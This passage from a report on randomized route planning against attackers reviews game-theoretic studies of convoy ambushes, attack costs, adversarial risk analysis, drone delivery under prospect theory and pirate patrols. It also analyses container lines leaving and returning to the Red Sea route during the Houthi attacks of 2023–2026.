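The route mixtures for the supply runs assume that the attacker's only aim is to cause the losses the planner wants to avoid, and that both sides weigh probabilities correctly. But real attackers also care about what they stand to lose in an ambush, and people often misjudge probabilities. Studies of convoys and delivery drones show how much a plan changes when either assumption fails.

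### Convoys on open ground

Boidot and Feron (2012) keep both assumptions in *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*. In their ambush game, a convoy travels repeatedly between the same two places, and an attacker sets one ambush on each trip. Both sides choose before each trip starts.

A convoy that can leave the road has more routes than a road map shows, so Boidot and Feron built their network by placing points across the terrain and linking each one to its neighbours. Randomly placed points led to erratic routes that didn't seem to avoid dangerous ground. A regular grid with links to all eight neighbours worked best but needed many edges. Joining the same grid into triangles gave nearly the same routes with fewer edges, so they used that version.

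Each point has a number for the loss the convoy would suffer in an ambush there. A linear program then finds the probability that the convoy uses each edge, subject to three conditions:

- The probabilities on the edges leaving the start add up to 1, as do those on the edges entering the destination.
- At every other point, the probability of arriving equals the probability of leaving.
- At every point, the loss multiplied by the probability of passing through is at most z.

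The program minimizes z, the average loss against an attacker who knows the probabilities and therefore attacks the point with the highest product. This is the smuggler's flow problem with losses in place of detection probabilities. The convoy picks its route by making a random draw at each point, using the probabilities of the edges that lead out of it.

Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, give an example in which every route passes through one of two points near the destination. If every ambush does the same harm, the convoy should use each point half the time, and the attacker catches it on half the trips. If an ambush did 3 units of harm at one point and 1 at the other, the convoy should use the more dangerous point on a quarter of trips, for an average loss of 0.75 units.

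When all losses are equal, the chance of an ambush is one divided by the number of separate routes, as it was for a smuggler facing perfect checkpoints. On open ground, the number of separate routes depends on how far an ambush reaches. *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments* (Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron, 2014) gives an example in which the ground between start and destination is seven ambush areas wide. Once the network has enough points for a route through each area, the chance of an ambush is one in seven, and adding more points doesn't lower it.

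### Comparison with fixed routes

Boidot and Feron compared the game solution with the shortest route and with a fixed route through low-risk points. The attacker expects the convoy to use the game solution on the first trip, but after many trips has learned any fixed route the convoy uses.

| Plan | Average length | Chance of ambush, first trip | Chance of ambush, after many trips | Average loss, after many trips |
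|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game solution | 89.57 | 33% | 33% | 1.09 |
| Shortest route | 31.24 | 33% | 100% | 5.99 |
| Low-risk route | 40.87 | 33% | 100% | 6.43 |

The low-risk route has the highest loss, probably because it keeps the overall risk low but can still include a dangerous point, and the attacker needs only one. On the first trip, the shortest route is no more likely to be ambushed than one chosen by the game solution, and it is about a third as long.

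The game solution gives such long routes because the program ignores distance. The 2014 paper found that routes could go round in circles where an ambush would do little harm. Boidot and Feron therefore minimised a weighted total, with 99% of the weight on the loss and 1% on the length. This cut the average length to 33.14, 6% more than that of the shortest route.

The new plan's loss isn't reported, but it can't be much higher than the old plan's 1.09. The old plan's weighted total is 0.99 × 1.09 + 0.01 × 89.57 = 1.97, and the new plan's total can't be higher. The new plan's loss is therefore at most about 1.66, far below the shortest route's 5.99.

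The choice of solver also affects how predictable the convoy is. On a network of eight points, one standard method spread the convoy over seven routes and another used only three. Both solutions are optimal against an attacker who commits to a plan before the convoy leaves, but with three routes the first turn reveals the rest of the trip, which would help an attacker who can watch the convoy leave.

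The loss values are the weak point of these models. Boidot and Feron assigned them arbitrarily in 2012. For the 2014 paper, they and Marzuoli interviewed former Army personnel about what makes an ambush dangerous, but in the examples the loss depends only on the vehicle's top speed at each place. At Fort Irwin in California, a car's best route is therefore through the lowlands, while a person on foot loses less by using the hills. Speed may be a fair guide to what the convoy stands to lose, but it doesn't account for what the attacker would have to spend or risk.

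### Attackers who pay for each attack

In *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012) give the attacker a cost for each attack. The planner still wants to minimise harm, while the attacker wants to maximise harm minus the cost. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the planner gains nothing from the attacker's cost.

In one example, two paths lead to the destination, and the attacker can attack one of them. An attack does harm of 102 on the top path and 3 on the bottom path. If attacks are free, the planner should use the top path on 3/105 of trips, or about 3%.

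Suppose attacking the top path reduces the attacker's payoff by 100. If the planner uses that path with probability f, the attacker's expected payoff is 102f − 100 from attacking it and 3(1 − f) from attacking the bottom path. These are equal when f = 103/105, so the planner now uses the dangerous top path on about 98% of trips.

However, the average harm is 2.9 with or without the cost. The attacker must still attack the top path 3% of the time to keep the planner indifferent between the two paths, because the planner's losses haven't changed. If the cost rose above 102, attacking the top path would never be worthwhile, and the planner could use that path every time without harm.

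Finding this equilibrium is no harder than solving a zero-sum game. The planner can't change what an attack costs, so the best route against any given attacker is the same whether or not the planner counts that cost. Okamoto and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly those of a zero-sum game in which the payoff is harm minus attack cost, and they solve that game with a linear program.

The planner can do better by letting the attacker learn the mixture. In a zero-sum game, such as the two-road game, this makes no difference. Here, if the planner uses the top path slightly less than 103/105 of the time and the attacker knows it, the attacker always prefers to attack the bottom path. The average harm falls from 2.9 to about 0.06.

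This advantage depends on knowing the attack cost accurately. If the true cost is 99 instead of 100, the attacker hits the top path every time, and the harm is about 100. A second attack that the planner did not expect also raises the harm to about 100. A planner who knows only that the cost is at least 80 can use the top path on just under 79% of trips, which limits the harm to about 0.63. If the planner knows nothing about the cost, the original 3% mixture limits the average harm from a single attack to 2.9.

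Okamoto and colleagues also solve versions in which the planner knows only the probabilities of the attacker's possible costs, gains and number of attacks. The equilibrium assumes that both players know these probabilities, but attackers who plant roadside bombs are unlikely to know an army's estimates.

### Beliefs in place of the worst case

In adversarial risk analysis, the planner forms beliefs about what the attacker will do and picks the best route given those beliefs, without relying on shared estimates or searching for an equilibrium. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Dynamic Network Routing* (Banks, 2011) presents a version that Banks and Shouqiang Wang developed for convoys facing roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

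Banks has two main objections to equilibrium play. It describes human behaviour poorly, so the planner may be guarding against choices a real opponent wouldn't make. An ordinary equilibrium also takes no account of a commander's intelligence about where the bombs are, which may be good but imperfect.

The difficulty is where the beliefs should come from. The game theorist Roger Myerson, whom Banks quotes, argued that a planner who tries to predict the attacker finds that the attacker's choice depends on a prediction of the planner. The planner is then back at the original problem and might as well solve the game. Banks's answer is a procedure called mirroring:

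1. The planner lists scenarios for what each side might gain or lose, with a probability for each.
2. In each scenario, the planner works out the attacker's best attack against the routes that the attacker expects.
3. Averaging these attacks over the scenarios gives a predicted probability for each attack.
4. The routes that the attacker expects must themselves be best against this prediction. If they aren't, the planner adjusts them and repeats the process.
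5. The planner picks the best route against the final prediction, using the convoy's true gains and losses.

Wang and Banks prove that a consistent prediction always exists. Their method for finding it worked in their tests, but they have not proved that it always works.

In the two-road game, the equilibrium mixture guarantees an average cost of 17.2. Reliable intelligence can help the traveler do better. If it puts the chance of an attack on the short road at 10%, that road costs only 12 on average, and it remains better than the guarantee as long as the chance is below 36%. But if the attacker planted the report and waits on the short road, the cost is 30.

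A planner can also rely only partly on the intelligence. Taking the short road on three trips in eight gives an average loss of about 16.1 if the 10% figure is right and at most 20 if it is wrong.

Banks's example has two routes, and the planner knows only the probabilities of three scenarios. Mirroring predicts an attack on the first route 30.0% of the time, and two equilibrium methods predict 30.2% and 30.1%, so the predictions barely differ when the planner has no intelligence about the attacker's plans.

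They do differ in what they recommend. In one scenario, the planner's payoffs, where higher is better, are:

| | Attack on the first route | Attack on the second route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner takes the first route | 0 | 7 |
| Planner takes the second route | 9 | 3 |

If the 30% prediction is right, the first route is worth 4.9 and the second 4.8, so the procedure always picks the first. A planner who takes the first route 46% of the time gets 4.85 whatever the attacker does. Following the prediction therefore gains 0.05 over this mixed plan if the prediction is right, but the payoff falls to zero if the attacker learns the route.

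Adversarial risk analysis recommends a single route whenever one route is better, which suits the one-off trip that Banks models. On a regular supply run, the planner would have to keep updating the prediction of the attacker's behavior as the attacker learned. Banks expects an accurate model of the attacker to give better results, but the examples only compare the predictions of different methods and don't test them against real attackers.

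### Drones and misjudged odds

The planner's judgement can fail too. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2017) models a company that flies a parcel from a warehouse to a customer past danger points, such as hills and tall buildings, from which an attacker could shoot down or jam the drone. The attacker picks one point, and an attack from there has a known probability of success. If the attack succeeds, the company sends a replacement from the warehouse. The company tries to minimise the average delivery time, which the attacker tries to maximise.

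The example network has a warehouse, a customer and eight danger points between them, in groups of three, two and three. A drone passes one point in each group, so there are 18 routes. The shortest route passes a point where attacks succeed 80% of the time. In equilibrium, the company prefers two slightly longer routes that avoid that point.

Sanjab and colleagues then replace the perfectly rational players with ones who follow prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They also judge a result as a gain or loss against a reference point, here the promised delivery time, and give losses more weight than gains.

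The 2017 model turns a probability p into exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ = 1 means no distortion. At γ = 0.1, the strongest distortion tested, an 80% chance of a successful attack feels like 42% and a 20% chance like 35%. All the points then look about equally dangerous, so the company takes the shortest route 94% of the time, but the average delivery takes 11% longer than at γ = 0.9.

Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2019), in *A Game of Drones*, make the model harsher. In 2017, the police cleared the route before the replacement flew. Now every replacement faces the same danger, and preparing one takes 5 units of time. An attacker who always waits at one point on the route therefore causes an average delay of

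p/(1 − p) × (time to reach the point + 5),

where p/(1 − p) is the average number of drones lost before one gets through. As on the two roads, the shortest route stays best if this delay is smaller than the detour around the point. The shortest route in the new example takes 16.8, and avoiding its most dangerous point adds only 0.9. A known attacker at that point would need a success rate below about 5% for the shortest route to remain the best choice, and the actual rate is 80%.

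If the operator can see where the attacker is, the attacker can at most force a detour with a travel time of 18.1. An attacker who hides its location and varies it at random raises the average to about 23. The operator gets this average by using the attacker's probabilities to choose a safer route, which takes 21.1 without an attack. The shortest route would average about 29 against the same attacker. But the safer route is fixed, so an attacker who noticed it and always waited at its last danger point would raise the average to about 35.

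The table shows how misjudgement changes the average of 23:

| Who misjudges | Condition | Change in average delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Target time of 15 | −7.5% |
| Both players | Target time of 30 | +14.4% |
| Operator only | Strongly distorted odds | +21.5% |
| Operator only | Losses count the same as gains | +4.1% |
| Operator only | Losses count five times as much | +1.3% |

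Misjudgement speeds up delivery in the first row because the attacker makes mistakes too. Every delivery misses a target of 15, so the operator takes the risk of using the shortest route. The attacker sees every late delivery as a gain and avoids risk by concentrating on the last three points, since every route must pass one of them. This leaves the shortest route less heavily targeted.

When only the operator misjudges the odds, the attacker takes advantage. When the misjudgment is severe, the operator flies through one of the points the attacker targets most, and the average delivery time rises from 23 to about 28. An operator who judged the odds correctly would average under 20 against the same attacker. The shortest route would also be faster than the operator's choice at every level of distortion tested, so a planner who gets the odds wrong can do worse by trying to outguess the attacker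 than by ignoring the attacker.

The effect of exaggerating losses is less clear. In the 2017 game, raising the weight on losses from 1 to 10 increased the share of trips on the shortest route from 51% to 81% and made deliveries slower. In the 2019 game, a higher weight brought the delivery time closer to the rational result.

These percentages come from two artificial networks and assumed levels of distortion, and neither study tested real operators or attackers. The 2019 paper also notes that although a drone would carry out its route policy automatically, a person with distorted perceptions would design that policy. A company with enough records of attacks to measure their success rates could avoid much of the delay by giving the route program those rates instead of an operator's impressions.

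## Merchant ships, the Red Sea and the Cape of Good Hope

Container ships between Asia and Europe have faced real attacks, unlike the trucks, convoys and drones in the last two sections, which were attacked only in models. The ships' shortest route passes through the Bab el-Mandeb strait off Yemen, up the Red Sea and through the Suez Canal. Sailing round Africa by the Cape of Good Hope instead adds about 3,500 nautical miles (6,500 km) between Singapore and Rotterdam. From December 2023 until the middle of 2026, most container lines took the longer route.

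### Leaving the canal and coming back

In November 2023, the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement aligned with Iran, announced that they would target Israeli ships in response to Israel's attacks in Gaza. They later widened their criteria, so other owners could no longer be sure their ships were safe. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) gives traffic figures from the data company Clarksons Research and the shipping association BIMCO. The unit is the TEU, the space one standard 20-foot container takes up.

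| Period | Container ship capacity through the canal, TEU a week |
|---|---|
| 2023, average until the last week | 1,290,000 |
| Last week of 2023 | 330,000 |
| February 2024 to mid-2026, average | 141,000 |
| First two weeks of October 2026 | 753,000 |

The average of 141,000 is 11% of the capacity in the same weeks of 2023. The October figure is 52% of the 1,457,000 recorded in the same two weeks of 2023, and is the first to exceed half the 2023 level.

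The Houthis stopped attacking merchant ships when the Gaza ceasefire began in October 2025, but most lines avoided the Red Sea for another nine months. A lack of attacks is weak evidence that a route is safe when few ships use it, because there is little to attack. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, which run a joint network called Gemini, announced on 6 July 2026 that one service between Asia and the Mediterranean would return to the Suez Canal. The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and Hapag to Shift One Route to Suez-Red Sea Transit* describes this as a renewed attempt.

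Other lines followed, and by mid-October they had announced changes to 16 services. On 15 November, the Japanese-owned line Ocean Network Express sent a ship through the canal, according to Ship & Bunker's *ONE Returns to Suez Canal as Container Lines Gradually Resume Transits* (2026). A day later, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd added three of their main services between Asia and Europe to those returning to the canal. These start on 4 December, 20 December and 14 January, according to Schuler's *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services* (2026).

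### Half, a third or two thirds

In early autumn 2026, Suez Canal traffic was 52% of its level in the same weeks of 2023. MarineLink also reports that 36% of container capacity travelling by either the canal or the Cape used the canal, up from 8% between 2024 and mid-2026 but below the 80% before the attacks. The 52% and 36% figures are consistent if total capacity on the two routes has grown by about 15% since 2023.

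Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* reports a much higher figure of 63% from the data company Alphaliner. That figure covers only services between the Far East and Europe, while the 36% also includes other trades, such as Asia to the US east coast. Alphaliner also counts the ships assigned to a service instead of the ships that pass through the canal. Of the 8.70 million TEU assigned to the trade, 5.50 million belonged to services that used the Red Sea between 15 September and 15 October.

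Suppose a weekly service has 12 ships of 15,000 TEU each. Once it switches to the Red Sea, it adds 180,000 TEU to Alphaliner's total, but only one ship passes through the Suez Canal in each direction every week, for a combined 30,000 TEU. Some ships on a switched service may still be on their way round Africa. The return to the Red Sea began mainly with southbound sailings, and in the third quarter northbound capacity was only 75% of southbound.

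Alphaliner's practice of counting assigned ships has the opposite effect, because a service round the Cape needs more ships to keep a weekly timetable and so weighs more in the count. If two services offer the same weekly capacity, but one uses 11 ships through the canal and the other 14 round the Cape, the canal's share is 44% by assigned ships and 50% by weekly sailings. Neither of Alphaliner's totals is for 2023, so the 63% does not measure how far canal traffic has recovered.

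### When the detour pays

A line chooses between two bills. Going through the Red Sea means paying the canal toll, extra insurance and extra crew pay, and accepting some chance of a successful attack. Going round the Cape means paying for more fuel and more days of the ship's time. The two routes cost the same when

q × L + insurance + crew pay = extra fuel + extra ship time − canal toll,

where q is the probability of a successful attack on one passage and L is the loss that insurance doesn't cover. L leaves out insured damage because the premium already pays for it, and counting the full value of the ship as well would charge the line twice for the same risk.

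According to Ship & Bunker, the Suez route saves around two weeks. At 15 knots, a ship covers 3,500 nautical miles in just under 10 days, so the calculation below uses both 10 and 14 days. On 16 November 2026, low-sulphur ship fuel averaged $805 a tonne across Singapore, Rotterdam, Houston and Fujairah.

The remaining inputs are round-number assumptions for a large container ship. It burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day, its time is worth $60,000 a day, and the canal toll is $600,000. The ship is worth $150 million, and the crew earns $50,000 extra for the passage. A successful attack costs the shipping line $50 million in uninsured losses from harm to the crew, lost business and time out of service.

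| | 14 extra days | 10 extra days |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel | $1.13 million | $0.81 million |
| Ship's time | $0.84 million | $0.60 million |
| Canal toll saved | −$0.60 million | −$0.60 million |
| Net cost of the detour | $1.37 million | $0.81 million |

Insurers charge a war-risk premium, usually a percentage of the ship's value, for entering a danger zone. The next table shows the chance of a successful attack at which the line should switch to the Cape:

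| War-risk premium | 14 extra days | 10 extra days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the ship's value | 1 in 43 | 1 in 83 |
| 0.25% | 1 in 53 | 1 in 132 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 88 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | always use the Cape | always use the Cape |

With a 14-day detour, a premium above about 0.88% makes it cheaper to send the ship round Africa, even if the line thinks an attack is impossible. With a 10-day detour, the threshold is about 0.5%. Insurers can therefore divert ships from the route by raising premiums. *AgentC* (Jakob, Vaněk and colleagues, 2011) reports that premiums for waters with known pirates had risen more than tenfold. A rise of that size would move a ship from the first row of the table to the last.

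In the two-road example at the start of this report, leaving the shortest path was worthwhile once the penalty exceeded the detour. For merchant ships, the uninsured loss alone is more than 36 times the cost of the longer detour, so attackers need to hit only a small share of ships to make the others avoid the Red Sea.

The cost of the detour also depends on what other shipping lines do. A weekly service needs one ship for each week of its round trip, so 10 extra days each way means about three more ships. BIMCO estimates that avoiding the canal raised worldwide demand for container ships by about 10%. When ships are scarce, each extra day at sea costs more. Scarcity also tends to raise the price of carrying a container, so a line loses less by going round the Cape if its competitors do too.

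Higher fuel prices give shipping lines more reason to use the canal. Hapag-Lloyd paid an average of $635 a tonne for fuel in the first nine months of 2026, up from $535 a year earlier. The $100 increase adds $140,000 to the cost of the 14-day detour. Maersk used 6.3% less fuel in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, before any of its joint services with Hapag-Lloyd had made a lasting return to the canal.

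### Different ships, different routes

On 20 July 2026, two weeks after Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced their return, the Houthis declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia and warned ships not to load or unload at its ports. According to MarineLink's *Oil Tankers Continue to Change Course After Houthi Threats* (2026), tankers carrying crude oil from the Saudi Red Sea port of Yanbu turned north towards the Suez Canal instead of passing Yemen on their way to Asia. Others stayed where they were and waited for instructions.

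By 3 August, six empty Saudi-flagged supertankers returning from Asia had also turned away and were heading for southern Africa, according to MarineLink's *Six Saudi-Flagged Tankers Change Course in Gulf of Aden* (2026). To reach Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports without passing Yemen, they would have to sail round Africa, through the Mediterranean and south through the Suez Canal, which Reuters calculated would add at least 25 days. An attack on an empty tanker destroys no cargo, so the operator must have judged the danger to be well above the level that container lines were accepting.

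In September, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd moved four more services back to the Suez Canal, according to MarineLink's *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Set for Return to Suez Canal Shipping* (2026). gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) reports that the *OOCL Portugal*, a container ship belonging to the Chinese group COSCO, went through the canal that month even though the Houthis were gaining ground around the Bab el-Mandeb strait.

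The difference is in q, the chance of an attack, which varied because the Houthis chose targets by nationality and trade links. Aspides, the European Union's naval force in the area, listed ships linked to Israel, the United States or Saudi Arabia as being at higher risk and advised them to stay away. The same company could therefore face a higher q on some voyages than on others. The *Xin Long Yang*, a tanker managed by COSCO and carrying Saudi crude, was one of those that turned back in July. A COSCO car carrier bound for the Saudi port of Jeddah appeared to turn away a day later. Two months after that, the *OOCL Portugal* kept to the Suez route.

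ZIM, an Israeli line, was still avoiding the Red Sea in October, which Ship & Bunker connects with Houthi threats against ships linked to Israel. Evergreen, a Taiwanese line, had not returned either, so links to Israel do not explain every decision. The French line CMA CGM had sailed through the Red Sea throughout the crisis. Naval protection may have made that more acceptable, since a frigate shot down a drone that threatened one of its largest ships, the *CMA CGM Champs Elysees*. The danger to these lines had fallen but not disappeared.

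### Hiding the ship

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Tracking websites publish the signals, so reporters and the Houthis could both follow the tankers as they turned round. Aspides advised any ship that had recently called at a Saudi port or handled cargo there to minimise its AIS signals and limit other public information that could help an attacker.

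In the two-road game, the planner loses 17.2 on average if the attacker can't see the route and 19 if the attacker can. Turning off a ship's signal helps keep the attacker from seeing the route, but it can't hide much of it, because every ship that uses the southern Red Sea has to pass through a strait about 30 km wide. The signal mainly reveals which ships have Saudi links and when they will arrive.

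Suppose 100 ships pass in a week, five of them have Saudi links, and the Houthis can strike two. If the Houthis can identify the five, each of those has a 40% chance of being struck. If they can't tell the ships apart and strike anyway, the chance falls to 2% for those five but rises from zero to 2% for the other 95. Concealment moves part of the danger onto ships without Saudi links, so those ships have good reason to make their identity as plain as possible.

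### A game between ships and pirates

Pirates usually want any ship they can board. They also have to find it, so here a ship can gain by being unpredictable. Vaněk, Jakob and colleagues (2011), in *Iterative Game-theoretic Route Selection for Hostile Area Transit and Patrolling*, designed a game for this kind of crossing. Earlier security games had kept one player in a fixed place, such as a checkpoint, while theirs lets both players move:

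- The traveller enters a graph at one of its entry nodes and has to reach any exit node.
- The patroller leaves a base and has to return to it within a limited number of steps, as a pirate boat has to return for fuel.
- Both move at the same speed and know the map, but neither sees the other until they meet. The patroller doesn't know whether the traveller has entered the area yet.
- A meeting occurs if their routes share a node or an edge, or if they pass in opposite directions on the same edge. Each place has a set probability that a meeting there ends in capture.

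The patroller maximises the probability of capture and the traveller minimises it, so the game is zero-sum.

A simplified version shows how a pirate boat's limited range affects the solution. Ships can cross a gulf by three parallel lanes, and the boat can search one lane per trip. It has less time to search lanes farther from its base, so its chance of catching a ship is 60% in the near lane, 40% in the middle lane and 20% in the far lane. A ship that always uses the far lane faces a 20% risk once the pirates notice. By the same flow calculation as for the smuggler, the ship should use the far lane on 55% of trips, the middle lane on 27% and the near lane on 18%. The risk is then 11%, whichever lane the pirates search.

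In the full game, one patrol can cross several lanes, and a traveller can be caught only once, so the risks at different places don't simply add up. Finding the best response is NP-hard, as it was for the checkpoints in Mumbai. Vaněk and colleagues therefore used an accelerated oracle method, which saves time much as SNARES does, by running the exact search only to check whether it can stop. These were the running times in seconds:

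| Method | Open grid | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Adding strategies for one player | 7.2 | 76.7 |
| Adding strategies for both players | 91.1 | 29.8 |
| Accelerated, one player | 6.2 | 18.7 |

The open grid represents areas such as the sea. The largest grid solved, with 12 by 4 nodes and about 25,000 possible patrols, is tiny compared with a shipping region. The illustrated example uses streets in northern Taipei, where the patroller catches the traveller 14.6% of the time in equilibrium.

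The same group applied the game to ships in the Gulf of Aden, where Somali pirates were active. Merchant ships there followed a recommended corridor, and Jakob and colleagues point out that a fixed corridor makes it easier for pirates to plan attacks. Their version of the game also takes travel time into account, so ships don't make long detours just to be unpredictable. *AgentC* reports that the method could at best halve the attack rate.

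*Agents vs. Pirates* (Jakob, Vaněk and colleagues, 2012) compares the game's probabilities with a baseline that already scattered ships at random, either around the middle of the corridor or between several corridors. In the best case, the game's probabilities halved the number of simulated attacks. This is one of the few comparisons with simple randomising, and it suggests that calculating the probabilities can matter a good deal.

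Of the five defences that Jakob and colleagues considered, random routing was the only one not in active use at the time. Corridors are predictable, but they make it easier for navy ships to protect the traffic, so a predictable route can be the better choice if warships patrol it. In the first nine months of 2011, Somali pirates made 194 attacks and hijacked 24 ships, so about seven attacks in eight failed.

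### Fixed detours and hidden moves

The pirate game fits the Gulf of Aden much better than the choice between the Red Sea and the Cape. A ship crossing open water has many lanes of similar length, and a pirate boat can search only a few. A ship bound for Europe has two main routes, and the Houthis can reach only the one through the Red Sea. Under the two-road formulas, if an attacker can't harm the long road and the penalty exceeds the detour, the planner should take the long road every time. Splitting ships between the routes would expose some to danger without making the Cape any safer, since it was already safe.

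The fall to 11% of normal traffic is therefore close to what the game predicts for an attacker willing to strike anyone. The game also predicts that the attacker rarely has to strike if the danger is great enough to keep ships away.

The Houthis also announced their targets first and the shipping lines then responded, which is the order of moves in Israeli and Wood's interdiction model. Maersk's policy has the form of a pure strategy, since the company uses the Suez Canal as long as the region's conflicts don't escalate and otherwise goes round the Cape.

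The October figure of 36% through the canal combines many fixed decisions by lines with different risks and costs, some of which had already switched while others were still waiting. It does not reflect a mixed strategy, in which the industry would send about one ship in three by the short route to keep attackers guessing. The lines published their choices, so attackers could look them up. Maersk, for example, named the ship that would start the first of its December services, the port it would leave from and the date.

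The game is also not zero-sum, because a strike on a neutral ship may harm the Houthis, for example by provoking a military response or ending a truce that suits them. In the game with attack costs in the previous section, a planner could use a dangerous path every time if attacking it was not worthwhile for the attacker. After the Gaza ceasefire, a container line without Saudi or Israeli links was in roughly that position, but a Saudi tanker was not.

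Hiding AIS signals is the closest this case comes to an equilibrium, because ships choose what to reveal and attackers choose whom to strike without full knowledge. Each ship's risk also depends on how many others sail. If the Houthis can make four strikes a month on ships they cannot identify, each ship faces a 10% risk when 40 pass and a 1% risk when 400 do. Each shipping line that returns then makes the route safer for the next, so traffic can stay very low for years and then recover within months.
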